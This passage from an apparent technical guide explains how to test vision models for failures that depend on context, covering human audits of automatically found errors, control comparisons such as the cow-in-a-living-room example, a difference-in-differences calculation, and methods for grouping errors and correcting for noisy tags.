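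The plan's first pass would miss more than half of the cells with a 1% fault rate, so cells where a rare fault would be serious need about 375 pictures each from the start.

Human review matters even when a program searches for failures. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) trained a program to ask questions that a vision-language model gets wrong. The program found 126 failures, compared with 109 for the best alternative, but another vision-language model decided what counted as a failure. *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) reports a human audit of 100 failures found by an automatic search. Only 45 were clear model errors. The stored answer was wrong in 37 cases, and the other 18 were ambiguous.

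### Three controls

A confirmed error can still have a cause other than the setting, so each suspicious cell needs comparisons. If a detector often misses a cow that an experimenter has drawn into a living room, these three are the most useful:

| Control | Example | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| The same edit with a fitting object | A lamp drawn at the same spot | The edit or the spot causes the error |
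| The same object in a fitting place | The same cow drawn into a meadow | The cow is hard to recognise after any edit |
| A recognition check | The cow on a plain background | The model or judge can't recognise this cow at all |

For the edit with a fitting object, Li pasted each object back into its own photograph. This changed accuracy on the new photographs by more than one percentage point for 6 of the 20 classifiers tested. Li left those six out of the main result, although including them hardly changed it. Prabhu and colleagues had their system redraw photographs without changing the captions, and accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the original. Their control shows that redrawing alone lowers accuracy little, but it can't detect an edit that removes the labelled object.

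The recognition check would have raised doubts about the mug tested in 408 settings. On a plain white background, ResNet-18 recognised that mug only 13.4% of the time, while it recognised a baseball every time. Differences between settings can still be informative for an object like this, but the model's low overall accuracy on it isn't evidence of a context problem.

An automatic judge needs the same check, using pictures whose faults people have confirmed. Yang and colleagues' collection could supply some, because it contains tens of thousands of misplaced objects. The check should also include pictures of the same objects without faults, since vision-language judges tend to report objects that suit a scene even when they are absent.

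Two objects and two settings allow a stronger comparison. Suppose the detector misses the cow in 40% of living rooms and 20% of meadows, and the lamp in 15% of living rooms and 35% of meadows. The effect of the poor fit is then

[(40 − 15) + (35 − 20)] / 2 = 20 percentage points

If a cow is hard to recognise everywhere, both of its rates rise equally, and if a living room is cluttered, the rates for both objects there rise equally, so these difficulties cancel. If all four rates were 40%, the result would be zero, and the problem would have another cause. The same cancellation would help with the insertion profiles of units in a generator.

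### Sorting errors into named groups

A long list of faulty cells is hard to act on, but some of them may share a cause. For example, a detector might miss cows, dogs and horses in kitchens, bathrooms and offices because it has trouble with large animals indoors. *HiBug2* (2025) distinguishes two ways to find such groups. Older methods cluster the failed pictures by similarity and then describe each cluster. This can reveal a pattern that nobody thought to list, but the clusters may have no clear meaning. Newer methods first describe every picture with attributes, then look for combinations with many errors. The attributes provide a name for every group, but this approach can't find a pattern that no attribute describes.

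Prabhu and colleagues clustered similar changes of wording instead of clustering the pictures, then ranked the clusters by how much the model's confidence changed. They found that ResNet-50's recognition of a dog sled depended on the breed of the dogs, and its recognition of a howler monkey depended on the colour of the background. Because the system made each change itself, these clusters are better evidence of a cause than clusters of ordinary mistakes.

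A relation such as "partly hidden behind furniture" can span many rows and columns of the grid, so a ranking of single cells might miss it. Recent tools also try to describe relations. *GH-ESD* (2025) uses a language model to propose which relations cause failures, finds matching objects with a vision-language model, and then tests statistically whether errors follow the proposed pattern. *VISLIX* (2025) summarises groups of detection errors in free text and lets people search them interactively.

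The size of a group doesn't show whether it is a problem. Suppose 80 of 200 confirmed errors occur in kitchens. If kitchens make up 40% of the test pictures, 80 is the expected number, but if they make up 10%, errors are four times as common there as on average.

Wrong tags can also hide a group's high error rate. Suppose the error rate is 30% for objects behind furniture and 5% for all others. If half of the pictures tagged "behind furniture" don't belong in the group, its measured error rate is only 17.5%. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) estimates how noisy the tags are, corrects the error rates, and ranks the groups again. The highest-ranked groups then need new test pictures, just as the worst cells do, because a search through many combinations of tags will find some that look bad by chance.
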